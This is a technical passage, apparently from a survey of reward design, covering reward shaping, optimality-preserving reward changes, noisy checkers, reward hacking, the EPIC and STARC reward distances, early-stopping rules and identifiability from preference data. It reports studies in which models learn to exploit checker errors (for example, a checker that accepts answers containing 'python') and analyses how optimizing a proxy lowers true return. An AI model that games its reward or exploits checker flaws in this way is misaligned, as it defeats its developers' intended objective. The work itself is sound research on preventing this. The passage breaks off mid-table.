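Rewards built from automata are often as sparse as a reward for reaching the charger, since the agent may get nothing until it completes a long sequence of subgoals. A potential on the automaton's states can reward each completed subgoal, but it doesn't guide the agent towards the next one. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier et al., 2026) therefore defines a potential Φ(s, q) on the product of the environment and the automaton. While the current subgoal is to pick up a cube, for example, the potential can rise as the gripper approaches the cube. When the automaton moves to its next state, the potential starts to measure progress towards the next subgoal.

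The proof is the same as before, with (s, q) in place of s. If an episode ends at step T, the leftover term is γ^TΦ(s_T, q_T), which Cloete and colleagues remove by setting the final potential to 0 whether the agent succeeded or failed. They also rescale the potential during training, but only between episodes, so that the terms still cancel.

In simulations with a robot arm picking up and placing cubes, shaping raised success rates from near zero to between 76% and 97%, depending on the task. It also greatly sped up learning for a pair of drones. It made little or no difference for a four-legged robot walking between coloured zones or for an agent on a grid, which suggests that finding the subgoals was not the main difficulty in those two cases.

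These agents maximize a discounted reward of 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for violating it. Cloete and colleagues state that shaping preserves the optimal policy for this reward, which favours early success, but that this policy may not be the one most likely to meet the LTL goal. The delivery robot with the 30-step safe route has the same problem. Any potential lowers the discounted values of its two routes by the same amount, so the robot still takes the risky route.

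A reward machine with limit-average reward avoids this error, and shaping works there too if the designer sets γ to 1 in the formula for F. After T steps the extra rewards add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), so their average per step approaches 0 as T grows.

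## The full set of reward changes that keep the same optimal policies

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, and when the environment is fixed, many other reward changes do too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (Skalse et al.) characterises the full set for finite environments with discounted reward.

Their framework starts from what the designer wants to compute from the reward, such as its optimal policies, its Q-values or its ordering of all policies. Two rewards are in the same class for that use if they give the same result, and a proxy is good enough if it is in the same class as the true reward.

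### Four ways to change a reward

Suppose the delivery robot has three actions in the hall. The long route always leads to the charger and earns 8. The short route leads to the charger with probability 0.9 and earns 10. Otherwise the robot falls into the stairwell and earns −20, so the short route's mean reward is 9 − 2 = 7. Waiting earns 0 and leaves the robot in the hall. Each action takes one step, the episode ends at the charger or in the stairwell, and γ is 0.9. Always taking the long route is worth 8, always taking the short route is worth 7, and waiting forever is worth 0.

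*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive constant. Tripling the rewards gives values of 24, 21 and 0.

*Potential-based shaping* with a potential of 5 in the hall and 0 in the final states subtracts 5 from the reward for each route. It also adds 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 to each step of waiting, which totals −5 after discounting if the agent waits forever. The values become 3, 2 and −5.

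*Redistribution over next states* changes the rewards for an action's possible next states but keeps the action's mean reward the same. For example, the short route could earn 5 at the charger and 25 in the stairwell, since 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7. The robot then gets more for falling than for arriving, yet no policy's value changes. Redistribution also allows any reward for transitions that never happen. But it depends on the exact transition probabilities. If the robot slipped with probability 0.2, the altered rewards would make the short route worth 9, more than the long one, although its true value would be 4.

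A general *optimality-preserving transformation* allows much more. The designer picks any function Ψ of states, and then any reward R₂ that satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, where E is the average over next states s′. The two sides must be equal for the actions that are optimal under the true reward, and only for those.

For the robot, let Ψ be 2 in the hall and 0 in the final states. The reward for the long route must then be exactly 2. The short route can have any mean reward below 2, for example −50. The reward for waiting must be less than 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2 per step, for example 0.1, which makes waiting forever worth 1. The long route is still best, but waiting forever is now better than the short route.

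### Why the inequality covers every case

Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same set of optimal policies exactly when such a transformation turns one into the other. In the proof, Ψ is the optimal value function of the new reward.

1. The optimal value of a state is the highest total, over all actions, of the mean reward plus γ times the mean optimal value of the next state. Only one function satisfies this equation in every state. If two did, and the largest gap between them were d, the equation would limit that gap to γd, so d must be 0.
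2. Each state has at least one optimal action, for which the two sides of the inequality are equal. Ψ therefore satisfies the equation, so it is the optimal value function for R₂, and the actions that reach equality are the optimal ones for R₂. By construction, these are also the optimal actions for the true reward.
3. Conversely, if some reward has the same optimal actions as the true one, its own optimal value function meets the conditions on Ψ.

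*On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the potential is the optimal value function, no shaped reward is positive. With a potential of 8 in the hall, the robot's mean rewards become 0 for the long route, −1 for the short route and −0.8 for waiting. Each number is the loss from taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. A designer can get every other reward with the same optimal policies by choosing negative numbers to replace −1 and −0.8, then applying shaping and redistribution.

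Alur and colleagues' definition of an optimality-preserving proxy is slightly looser, because it lets the proxy drop some optimal policies. A proxy meets this definition if at least one optimal action in each state reaches equality and no suboptimal action does.

### Changes that keep the order of all policies

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the agent can reach every state, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. Their proof, like the linear-program test for Markov rewards, treats a policy's value as a sum of mean rewards weighted by discounted frequencies.

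1. Because values are weighted sums of this kind, two rewards can agree on the order of all policies only if one reward's values equal a positive constant a times the other's, plus a constant b. Scaling produces the factor a. A potential of −b in the starting states produces the constant b.
2. Any remaining difference between the rewards must leave every policy's value unchanged. Redistribution accounts for all differences that keep the mean rewards the same, so only changes to the mean rewards are left to explain.
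3. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 mean rewards. The frequencies of all policies span 31 dimensions, so the changes that affect no policy's value have 40 − 31 = 9. Potentials whose average over the starting states is 0 already supply 9 dimensions of such changes, so there is no room for any other kind.

The same count explains why the class for optimal policies is so much larger. A designer keeping the order has 11 free numbers for 40 mean rewards: 10 potentials and one scale. If each state has one optimal action, a designer keeping only the optimal policies has 40 free numbers, as many as there are mean rewards: 10 values of Ψ and a separate loss for each of the 30 suboptimal actions. A small enough error in any of the mean rewards therefore leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but almost every such error changes the order of some pair of policies.

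Even with one state and three actions, infinitely many rankings of policies share the same optimal policy. Suppose the actions give rewards of 1, x and 0, with x between 0 and 1. The first action is always best. But a policy that chooses the first or last action with equal probability has an expected reward of 0.5, so it ranks above the middle action if x is 0.4 and below it if x is 0.6. Changing the probabilities changes the value of x at which the ranking switches, so every value of x gives a different ranking.

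Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some pair of rewards has the same optimal policies but orders policies differently in every environment except those with one state and two actions.

A designer who wants to change the order of policies and still be sure of keeping the optimal ones must fit the reward change to the true reward, as the exploration method ADOPS does. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that if adding a fixed reward F preserves the optimal policies for *every* true reward, it also preserves the order of all policies. This follows from the case where the true reward is 0 everywhere. Every policy is then optimal, so every policy must also be optimal under F alone, which means they all earn the same amount from F. Adding F to any other reward therefore changes every policy's value by the same amount.

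### Policies that depend on the size of the reward

Some policies choose better actions more often without ruling out the others. The *Boltzmann-rational* policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−β × loss), with the loss defined above. A higher β favours the best action more strongly. The *maximal causal entropy* policy maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness with weight 1/β. Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping and redistribution are the only reward changes that leave both of these softmax-type policies unchanged.

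With β = 1, the Boltzmann-rational robot takes the long route with probability 0.55, waits with probability 0.25 and takes the short route with probability 0.20. Doubling all rewards doubles the losses, which raises the probability of the long route to 0.75. Shaping has no effect because it doesn't change the losses. The policy also determines the losses, because the logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities is β times the difference between their losses. The losses determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution.

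If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution leaves it unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding result for entropy-regularized policies, that two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by shaping.

The classes form a sequence from the finest to the coarsest:

| What the designer needs | Redistribution | Shaping | Positive scaling | Any optimality-preserving change |
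|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-values | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Softmax-type policy | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Order of all policies | safe | safe | safe | unsafe |
| Set of optimal policies | safe | safe | safe | safe |

A proxy good enough for one row is also good enough for every row below it. All four rows assume that the agent uses the proxy in the same environment and with the same discount factor.

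### A checker that makes random mistakes

A proxy can make many mistakes and still preserve the order of all policies. Suppose a program that checks a language model's answers passes right answers with probability 0.9 and wrong answers with probability 0.1. If a policy answers correctly with probability p, its mean reward is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

The expected proxy reward is 0.8p plus a constant, where p is the policy's true success rate. The constant is the same for every policy because the checker gives one reward per answer. The proxy therefore ranks all policies by p, even though one in ten of the checker's verdicts is wrong.

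Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give the general formula for the scaling factor, J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the fraction of wrong answers the checker passes and ρ⁻ is the fraction of right answers it rejects. A positive J keeps policies in the correct order, a J of 0 gives every policy the same reward, and a negative J reverses the order. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) advises developers to estimate J early, because more training cannot make up for a J of 0 or less.

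The formula requires the checker's errors to depend only on whether the answer is right. Suppose one policy is right with probability 0.3 and otherwise gives a kind of wrong answer that passes half the time. It scores 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. A policy that is right with probability 0.6 and makes ordinary mistakes scores only 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, even though it is right twice as often.

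The checker still preserves the optimum if the model can find the right answer to every question, because right answers pass more often (0.9) than these wrong ones (0.5). But if the two policies above are the best the model can learn, training favours the worse one. An order-preserving proxy avoids this problem, because a correct order of all policies is also correct for any subset.

Gupta and Joshi review 58 studies of checker errors and conclude that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, the model Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped (J = 0.2), compared with 75.85% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped (J = 0.4), so a correct order does not guarantee that training succeeds.

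Gupta and Joshi report that random errors can also lower final accuracy when training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. This may be because the best policy under such a penalty is of the softmax type, which, as the table shows, depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying the reward by 0.8 has the same effect as increasing the penalty by 25%.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more damaging. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced the model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, which fits the calculation above for a model that can usually find the right answer.

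A checker can also have exploitable errors that a model never finds. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training with software tests that accept some incorrect programs. Training did not make wrongly accepted programs more common in any of the three model families. Making the tests stricter changed accuracy on held-out problems by 0.20 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

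## Proxies that are close to the true reward but not equivalent to it

An order-preserving proxy is safe even if training stops before reaching the optimum, because every step that raises the proxy return also raises the true return. Few proxies match the true reward that closely, so researchers have looked for weaker conditions.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward *unhackable* on a set of policies if raising the proxy return never lowers the true return. Formally, the set contains no two policies π and π′ with

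J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the expected return. Ties are allowed, so two policies can have the same proxy return and different true returns.

Their cleaning robot example shows the effect of leaving terms out of a proxy. Suppose cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen is truly worth 1 each, and the proxy omits the kitchen. If one set of cleaned rooms has a higher proxy return than another, it contains at least one more of the two rewarded rooms. The kitchen can offset at most 1 of that difference, so the true return cannot be lower, and the pair is unhackable. If the proxy also omits the bedroom, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic has a higher proxy return than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but a lower true return (1 versus 2).

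Skalse and colleagues suggest that an omission is harmless if the omitted terms together matter less than any term the proxy includes. This is right when the rooms the proxy includes are worth the same, but it can fail when their values differ. Suppose cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the omitted kitchen 0.8. Cleaning only the bedroom then has a higher proxy return than cleaning the attic and kitchen (1.5 against 1), but a lower true return (1.5 against 1.8).

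Even an unhackable proxy does not penalize a robot for neglecting what the proxy omits. If three rooms are worth 1 each and the proxy leaves out the kitchen, a robot that stops cleaning the kitchen loses 1 in true return, but its proxy return stays the same.

### Random policies and finite sets of policies

These examples assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, the proxy that omits only the kitchen becomes hackable, just as the earlier proxy that rewarded every room equally did.

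Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. On the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that return is linear in the *visit frequencies*, the discounted frequencies with which a policy takes each action in each state:

1. Because of this linearity, each reward has one direction, in the space of possible visit frequencies, in which return rises fastest. Let u be this direction for the true reward and v for the proxy, both of length 1.
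2. Take a policy that gives every action some positive probability. Its visit frequencies can shift slightly in any direction that the transition probabilities allow, and some other policy will have the new frequencies.
3. Shift them along v − u. If θ is the angle between u and v, the proxy return changes in proportion to v·(v − u) = 1 − cos θ, which is positive for any θ above 0. The true return changes in proportion to u·(v − u) = cos θ − 1, which is negative.
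4. An unhackable pair must therefore have θ = 0, which means that both rewards rank all policies the same way. The only exception is a reward that gives every policy the same return, because it has no direction of increase.

It doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because each set still contains a region in which frequencies can shift in every direction.

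If a finite set of policies includes at least two with different visit frequencies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. We can find one by gradually rotating the true reward towards a reward that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Returns change continuously, so two policies must tie before their order reverses. Stopping at the first tie therefore gives a proxy that assigns equal returns to some policies the true reward ranks differently, but reverses no pair. This result applies to the deterministic policies of a finite environment, since there are finitely many of them. For example, one environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies. Rewards can produce 12 of their 24 possible orderings, and in each of the 12 exactly one pair can be tied without making all four equal.

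The first theorem doesn't measure how much true return a step can lose, so it is less alarming than it sounds. At an angle of 5 degrees, the true return falls along v − u at only about 4% of its steepest rate. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts a proxy as hackable if some complicated behaviour has a low proxy return and a high true return, even though training on the proxy would be very unlikely to pass through that behaviour. They still conclude that rewards learned from data are almost certainly hackable, and they recommend validating the resulting policy before deploying it.

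### When the proxy omits something people value

Omitting something from the proxy can do much more damage when the agent can trade it for something the proxy rewards. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people want more of each of several attributes, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. The proxy depends on only some of these attributes.

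Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality. Suppose the system starts with 1 each for these two and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As it shifts resources evenly towards revenue and quality, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls. If no attribute can go below 0, the system ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and quality and nothing for the other two, a total of 14.1.

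Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit:

- For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. In other words, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level.
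- The minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. How low depends on the level of utility in question.

Under these conditions, maximizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives utility below the chosen level. Diminishing returns typically cause the first condition, since each further unit of revenue adds less value while each unit of diversity given up for it removes more. The condition fails if two attributes always trade one for one at equal value, because an agent can then move resources from one to the other forever without lowering total utility.

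A designer could require the agent to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility, but in the example no gain is possible, because with diversity and well-being fixed at 7, revenue and quality are already at their best combined value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell improve on this by letting the designer update the proxy. At each stage, the proxy contains the attributes that currently add the most and the least utility per unit of resources, and the agent holds the others fixed. The recommender would first trade diversity for revenue until both equal 5, then well-being for quality, and reach the optimum of 20. This solution requires concave utility, convex constraints, a designer who knows which attributes matter most at every stage, and an agent that can hold the others fixed.

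Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to specify to make a fixed proxy safe for a very capable agent. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, and assume that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other, or about which outcomes the agent can bring about. The proxy must then contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward, where p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which the agent could bring about any particular outcome. D measures how far the required level of safety is above the level an agent would reach by maximizing an unrelated reward.

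If the required level is 0.5, the other level is 0.01 and p is one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or less than a third of a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive amount, millions or billions of terabytes, because they treat an outcome as a long record of everything an agent observes and expect safe outcomes to be extremely rare among such records. The strength of the result therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how little the agent can generalize. They extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share one reward, but still assume that the groups are independent.

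They also prove that an agent held close enough to harmless baseline behaviour can improve on it with a proxy that contains arbitrarily little information. This requires some of the equally good baseline policies to turn out better than others in the actual environment.

### A small error on every transition

A designer gets a simple guarantee if they can show that the proxy reward differs from the true reward by at most ε on every transition. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the proxy.

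1. For any policy, the two returns differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1 − γ).
2. The true return of π* is therefore at most its proxy return plus ε/(1 − γ).
3. The proxy return of π* is at most that of π̂, because π̂ maximizes the proxy.
4. The proxy return of π̂ is at most its true return plus ε/(1 − γ).

Together, these steps show that π̂ loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 2, compared with a highest possible return of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

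The bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose one action earns a true reward of 0.51 per step forever, another earns 0.49, and the proxy gives 0.50 for both. An agent maximizing the proxy may choose the second action, losing 0.02 per step, or exactly 2 in total.

The argument also works for training that stops early, because step 3 only requires one policy's proxy return to be at least as high as the other's. If training raises the proxy return, the true return falls by at most 2. If training ends with a proxy return 0.5 below the maximum, the true return is at most 2.5 below its maximum.

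The weak point is the requirement that the error be small on *every* transition. Suppose the proxy is exact except on one transition, which has a true reward of 0 but a proxy reward of 1, and the agent can repeat it forever. An agent that could earn 0.99 per step elsewhere will repeat this transition instead and lose 99 out of 100. Checking the proxy on ordinary behaviour may never reveal the mistake.

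The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Potential-based shaping can change the reward on every transition by a large amount without changing the ranking of policies. Some researchers have therefore defined reward distances that ignore such changes.

### Distances that ignore harmless changes

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first widely used distance of this type, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It has two steps. The first replaces a reward R with a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping:

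R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by some amount, the average that the formula subtracts falls by the same amount, so the two changes cancel.

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant changes neither the correlation nor the distance.

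Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for one reward loses at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ) under another reward R, where D is the EPIC distance between the two rewards, ‖R‖ measures the size of R, and γ is the discount factor. The constant K is large if the optimal policies make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. The bound is loose. With K = 1, ‖R‖ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is still 16 at a distance of 0.01.

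A maze reward called Mirage was designed to test how much the distance between two rewards depends on the transitions used to measure it. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. Measured on transitions from a random policy, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward, while a reward learned from preference comparisons was 0.069 away. But agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, against −5.6 for the learned reward. A mixture of random and expert behaviour did reach the spot, and on transitions from that mixture, Mirage's distance from the true reward rose to 0.397.

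*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that when coverage is broad, the standardizing step can evaluate a learned reward on transitions unlike any in its training data, where its values are inaccurate. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses the environment's transition probabilities but has no regret bound.

In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC measures loss relative to the size of the reward. Some rewards are large on every transition even though all policies earn nearly the same return, so a loss that is small relative to the reward may still be most of what the agent could have gained. Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances instead measure loss relative to the difference between the best and worst returns.

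A STARC distance first removes both shaping and redistribution over next states. One way is to pick any fixed policy, use its value function V as the potential, and average over next states:

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

It then divides the result by its length and measures the distance between the two standardized rewards. One version, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), halves this distance so that it lies between 0 and 1.

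In the earlier hall example, the long route is worth 8, the short route 7 and each step of waiting 0. If the fixed policy always takes the long route, the standardized rewards are 0, −1 and −0.8. A proxy that triples all rewards gives 0, −3 and −2.4. Dividing each set of values by its length makes the two sets identical, so this proxy's distance from the true reward is 0. A proxy that only raises the short route to 7.9 gives 0, −0.1 and −0.8, and its distance is 0.38.

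This second proxy still has the right optimum, but partial training on it can lower the true return. A robot that takes the long route with probability 0.98 and otherwise waits forever has a proxy return and a true return of 7.84. Switching to the short route raises the proxy return to 7.9 but lowers the true return to 7.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for each STARC distance d and each environment there is a constant U with the following property. If π₂ has at least the proxy return of π₁, then

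J_true(π₁) − J_true(π₂) ≤ U × (best true return − worst true return) × d.

The proof applies the uniform-error bound to the standardized rewards. A small distance between them limits the difference in every policy's return, and the last step converts this limit back to the original scale. There is also a lower bound. For another positive constant L, some pair of policies always has a loss of at least L times the same range times d. A small STARC distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both kinds of bound can differ from STARC only by bounded factors.

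The theorem doesn't guarantee that U is small, so a designer has to work out what distance is acceptable for each environment. The distance can also be hard to estimate. In a simulated task with a robot arm, the estimated distance for a shaped version of the true reward was about 0.9 when it should have been 0, and the estimate for the reversed reward was 1.7. The estimates still ranked the candidate rewards correctly. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, where exact calculation is possible, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

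### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues use the angle between the proxy and true rewards, which is equivalent to a STARC distance, to explain why, in practice, training on a proxy often improves the true return at first and then makes it worse.

The possible visit frequencies form a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Suppose the delivery robot makes one choice per episode. The true reward is 1 for the long route, 0.8 for the short route and 0 for waiting, and the proxy swaps the first two values. The polytope is then a triangle with one corner for each choice, and the angle between the two rewards is about 22 degrees.

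The robot starts by choosing each option with probability 1/3, for a true return of 0.6. Training that follows the steepest increase in the proxy return moves probability from waiting to both routes, and faster to the short one. The true return rises too. When the probability of waiting reaches 0, the robot takes the short route with probability 5/9 and the long one with probability 4/9, and its true return is 0.89. With no probability left on waiting, training can raise the proxy return only by moving probability from the long route to the short one. This lowers the true return to 0.8 by the time the robot always takes the short route.

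In larger environments, the path meets many such boundaries. At each one, it has to turn further from the direction in which the proxy would rise fastest without boundaries. The true return may keep rising after a turn, but the risk that it will fall grows as training continues. A smaller angle between the two rewards reduces this risk.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for such falls in grids, trees and random environments. They drew the true rewards at random and made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second random reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which covered 30,400 data points. These falls therefore don't require an unusual environment, but real designers don't choose proxies at random, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often their proxies fail.

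### When to stop training

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping. Let θ be an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If a training step makes an angle φ with the direction of the proxy, its angle with the true reward is at most φ + θ. As long as this sum does not exceed 90 degrees, the step cannot lower the true return. In terms of quantities the designer can measure, training should stop as soon as

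(increase in proxy return) / (distance moved in visit frequencies) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward),

where the length leaves out the parts of the reward that have no effect on the order of policies.

For the robot, the length is 0.75 and sin 22° is 0.37, so the threshold is their product, 0.28. The proxy return rises at a rate of 0.75 in the first stretch of training and 0.14 in the second. The second rate is below the threshold, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the true return is 0.89.

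Karwowski and colleagues prove that no true reward within angle θ of the proxy could have fallen before this point, and that the next step would lower at least one of them. If the rate of proxy improvement only declines, as it does under steepest ascent, the rule also selects the policy on the path with the best worst-case true return. However, most of the possible true rewards would have kept rising after that point. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

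Critics object that the rule needs an angle that designers can rarely measure. The angle depends on all states and actions, including those that ordinary behaviour never reaches, where proxies fail worst. A designer who estimates the angle from familiar behaviour will therefore tend to underestimate it, as the low distance for Mirage under narrow coverage illustrates. An underestimate removes the rule's protection. If the robot's designer assumed an angle of 10 degrees, the threshold would be 0.13, and training would continue until the true return fell to 0.8.

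Karwowski and colleagues reply that θ should express how accurate the designer believes the proxy to be. For a learned reward, the designer may be able to estimate θ from the learning method and the amount of data. If expert judgements of the true reward are available but expensive, the designer can use them to estimate the angle directly. They accept that if θ is too small, the result can be as bad as unrestricted training. If θ is too large, training is safe but stops sooner than necessary. An estimate based on expert judgements is useful only if the experts also see the unusual behaviour that training might produce.

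### Whether trained agents maximize reward

Results about maximizing a proxy also leave open whether trained agents maximize anything. Some researchers argue that a trained agent does not aim for reward. Common training methods make an action more likely if high reward followed it. This gives the agent habits that earned reward in the past, but it need not predict reward or seek more of it.

For example, a network that receives no input and chooses between two levers learns to pull the left one if only that lever gives reward during training. If the designers then stop training and move the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left and gets no reward.

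Others reply that the same training method can produce an agent that does pursue reward. Suppose the network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and the lever that gives reward changes from time to time during training. The network can learn to switch levers after a few failures, and it will keep doing so after training ends and its weights are fixed. Some systems also search for reward explicitly, for example by generating many answers and returning the one with the highest score. Whether an agent pursues reward therefore depends on the system, its inputs and how varied its training is.

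The uniform-error and STARC bounds hold whether a policy plans or acts from habit, because they compare only the returns of policies in one environment. The distinction matters when the environment changes. EPIC's regret bound for a new environment covers only policies that are optimal for the proxy there. The network that keeps pulling left is not optimal there, so even a perfect reward would not guarantee its behaviour. An agent that pursues the proxy may adapt to the new environment, but it may also find an error like Mirage's that no policy reached during training.

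## What preference data can reveal about the true reward

Designers who cannot write down a reward can often ask people which of two behaviours is better. They then fit a *reward model*, a function that assigns rewards to match these judgements, and train the agent to maximize it. For language models, developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). With finitely many judgements, the reward model contains errors, but even unlimited judgements may fit several rewards equally well. If those rewards have different optimal policies, no method that uses only the judgements can reliably find the right policy.

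### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual model of an annotator, the person who compares, is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If two behaviours have returns G₁ and G₂, the annotator prefers the first with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))),

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, the annotator picks the better behaviour 73% of the time if it is better by 1, and 95% of the time if it is better by 3.

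Since p rises steadily with the difference in return, a designer can reverse the formula:

G₁ − G₂ = (1/β) × log(p / (1 − p)).

Unlimited comparisons give the exact preference probability p for every pair, so they determine every return up to one shared constant. If β is unknown, the scale of the returns is also undetermined. Neither the constant nor the scale affects how policies are ranked.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (Skalse et al.) shows how precisely preference comparisons determine the reward. Comparisons of whole runs determine it up to potential-based shaping, with the same potential in every starting state, and arbitrary changes to transitions the agent can never reach. Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies. If annotators also compare fragments of runs, including a single step against no step, these comparisons determine the reward exactly on every possible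 transition.

An annotator who never makes a mistake provides less information about the true reward than one who makes more mistakes when outcomes are closer in value. Suppose a robot can lose a parcel, deliver it late or deliver it on time. One person values these outcomes at 0, 1 and 10, and another at 0, 9 and 10, so both rank them the same way. The robot must choose between a route that is always late and a shortcut that is on time half the time and otherwise loses the parcel. The shortcut has an expected value of 5 for both people, which is better than late delivery for the first person but worse for the second. Rankings of the three outcomes cannot show which route is better, however many the designer collects. Enough comparisons from Bradley–Terry annotators with β = 1 would show it, because they prefer late delivery to a lost parcel 73% of the time in the first case and 99.99% in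 the second.

Error-free rankings are enough to identify the best policy if the environment is deterministic, because the best policy then produces the run that ranks first. They are also enough if people rank gambles, which show how much people value each outcome relative to the others. For example, one person might be indifferent between a late delivery and a 10% chance of an on-time one (with the parcel otherwise lost), while another is indifferent at 90%. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences over all such gambles determine the reward up to the same changes as noisy comparisons do, plus positive scaling.

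They also warn that the result for noisy comparisons relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. Using the result also takes a lot of data, because mistakes are rare when the difference is large. An annotator with β = 1 makes about one mistake in 8,100 comparisons at a difference of 9, and one in 22,000 at a difference of 10.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparison probabilities cannot separate reward from annotators' attention and default choices. If 73% of annotators choose answer A over answer B, A may be better by 1, or better by 10 with annotators a tenth as attentive. A may also be worse by 1, with a habit of choosing longer answers adding 2 in its favour. More comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish these cases.

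The designer also has to know what annotators are judging. Suppose the robot moves towards its charger in one fragment and away from it in another, and earns no reward in either. An annotator who adds up rewards is indifferent, but one who considers how much reward the robot will lose through its mistakes prefers the first fragment. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that the second kind of judgement identifies the reward better.

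### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Annotators of language-model data usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes none of these comparisons, so they leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. This is harmless because the best answer to each prompt stays the best and, since the policy does not affect which prompts appear, every policy's average reward changes by the same amount.

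*ResponseRank* (2025) points out that two answers share the constant only if comparisons connect them, directly or through other answers. Suppose annotators compare two short answers with each other and two long answers with each other, but never a short one with a long one. Each pair then has its own constant, and the data do not determine which of the four answers is best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also concludes that comparisons identify reward differences only on the behaviour they cover.

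Rankings within each prompt determine the best answer to that prompt, but a model may be unable to give the best answer to every prompt. Training can improve some answers at the expense of others, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that rankings contain no information about how to make this trade. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, give an example in which a model must use one strategy for three prompts. With illustrative numbers, the strategies are worth:

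| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
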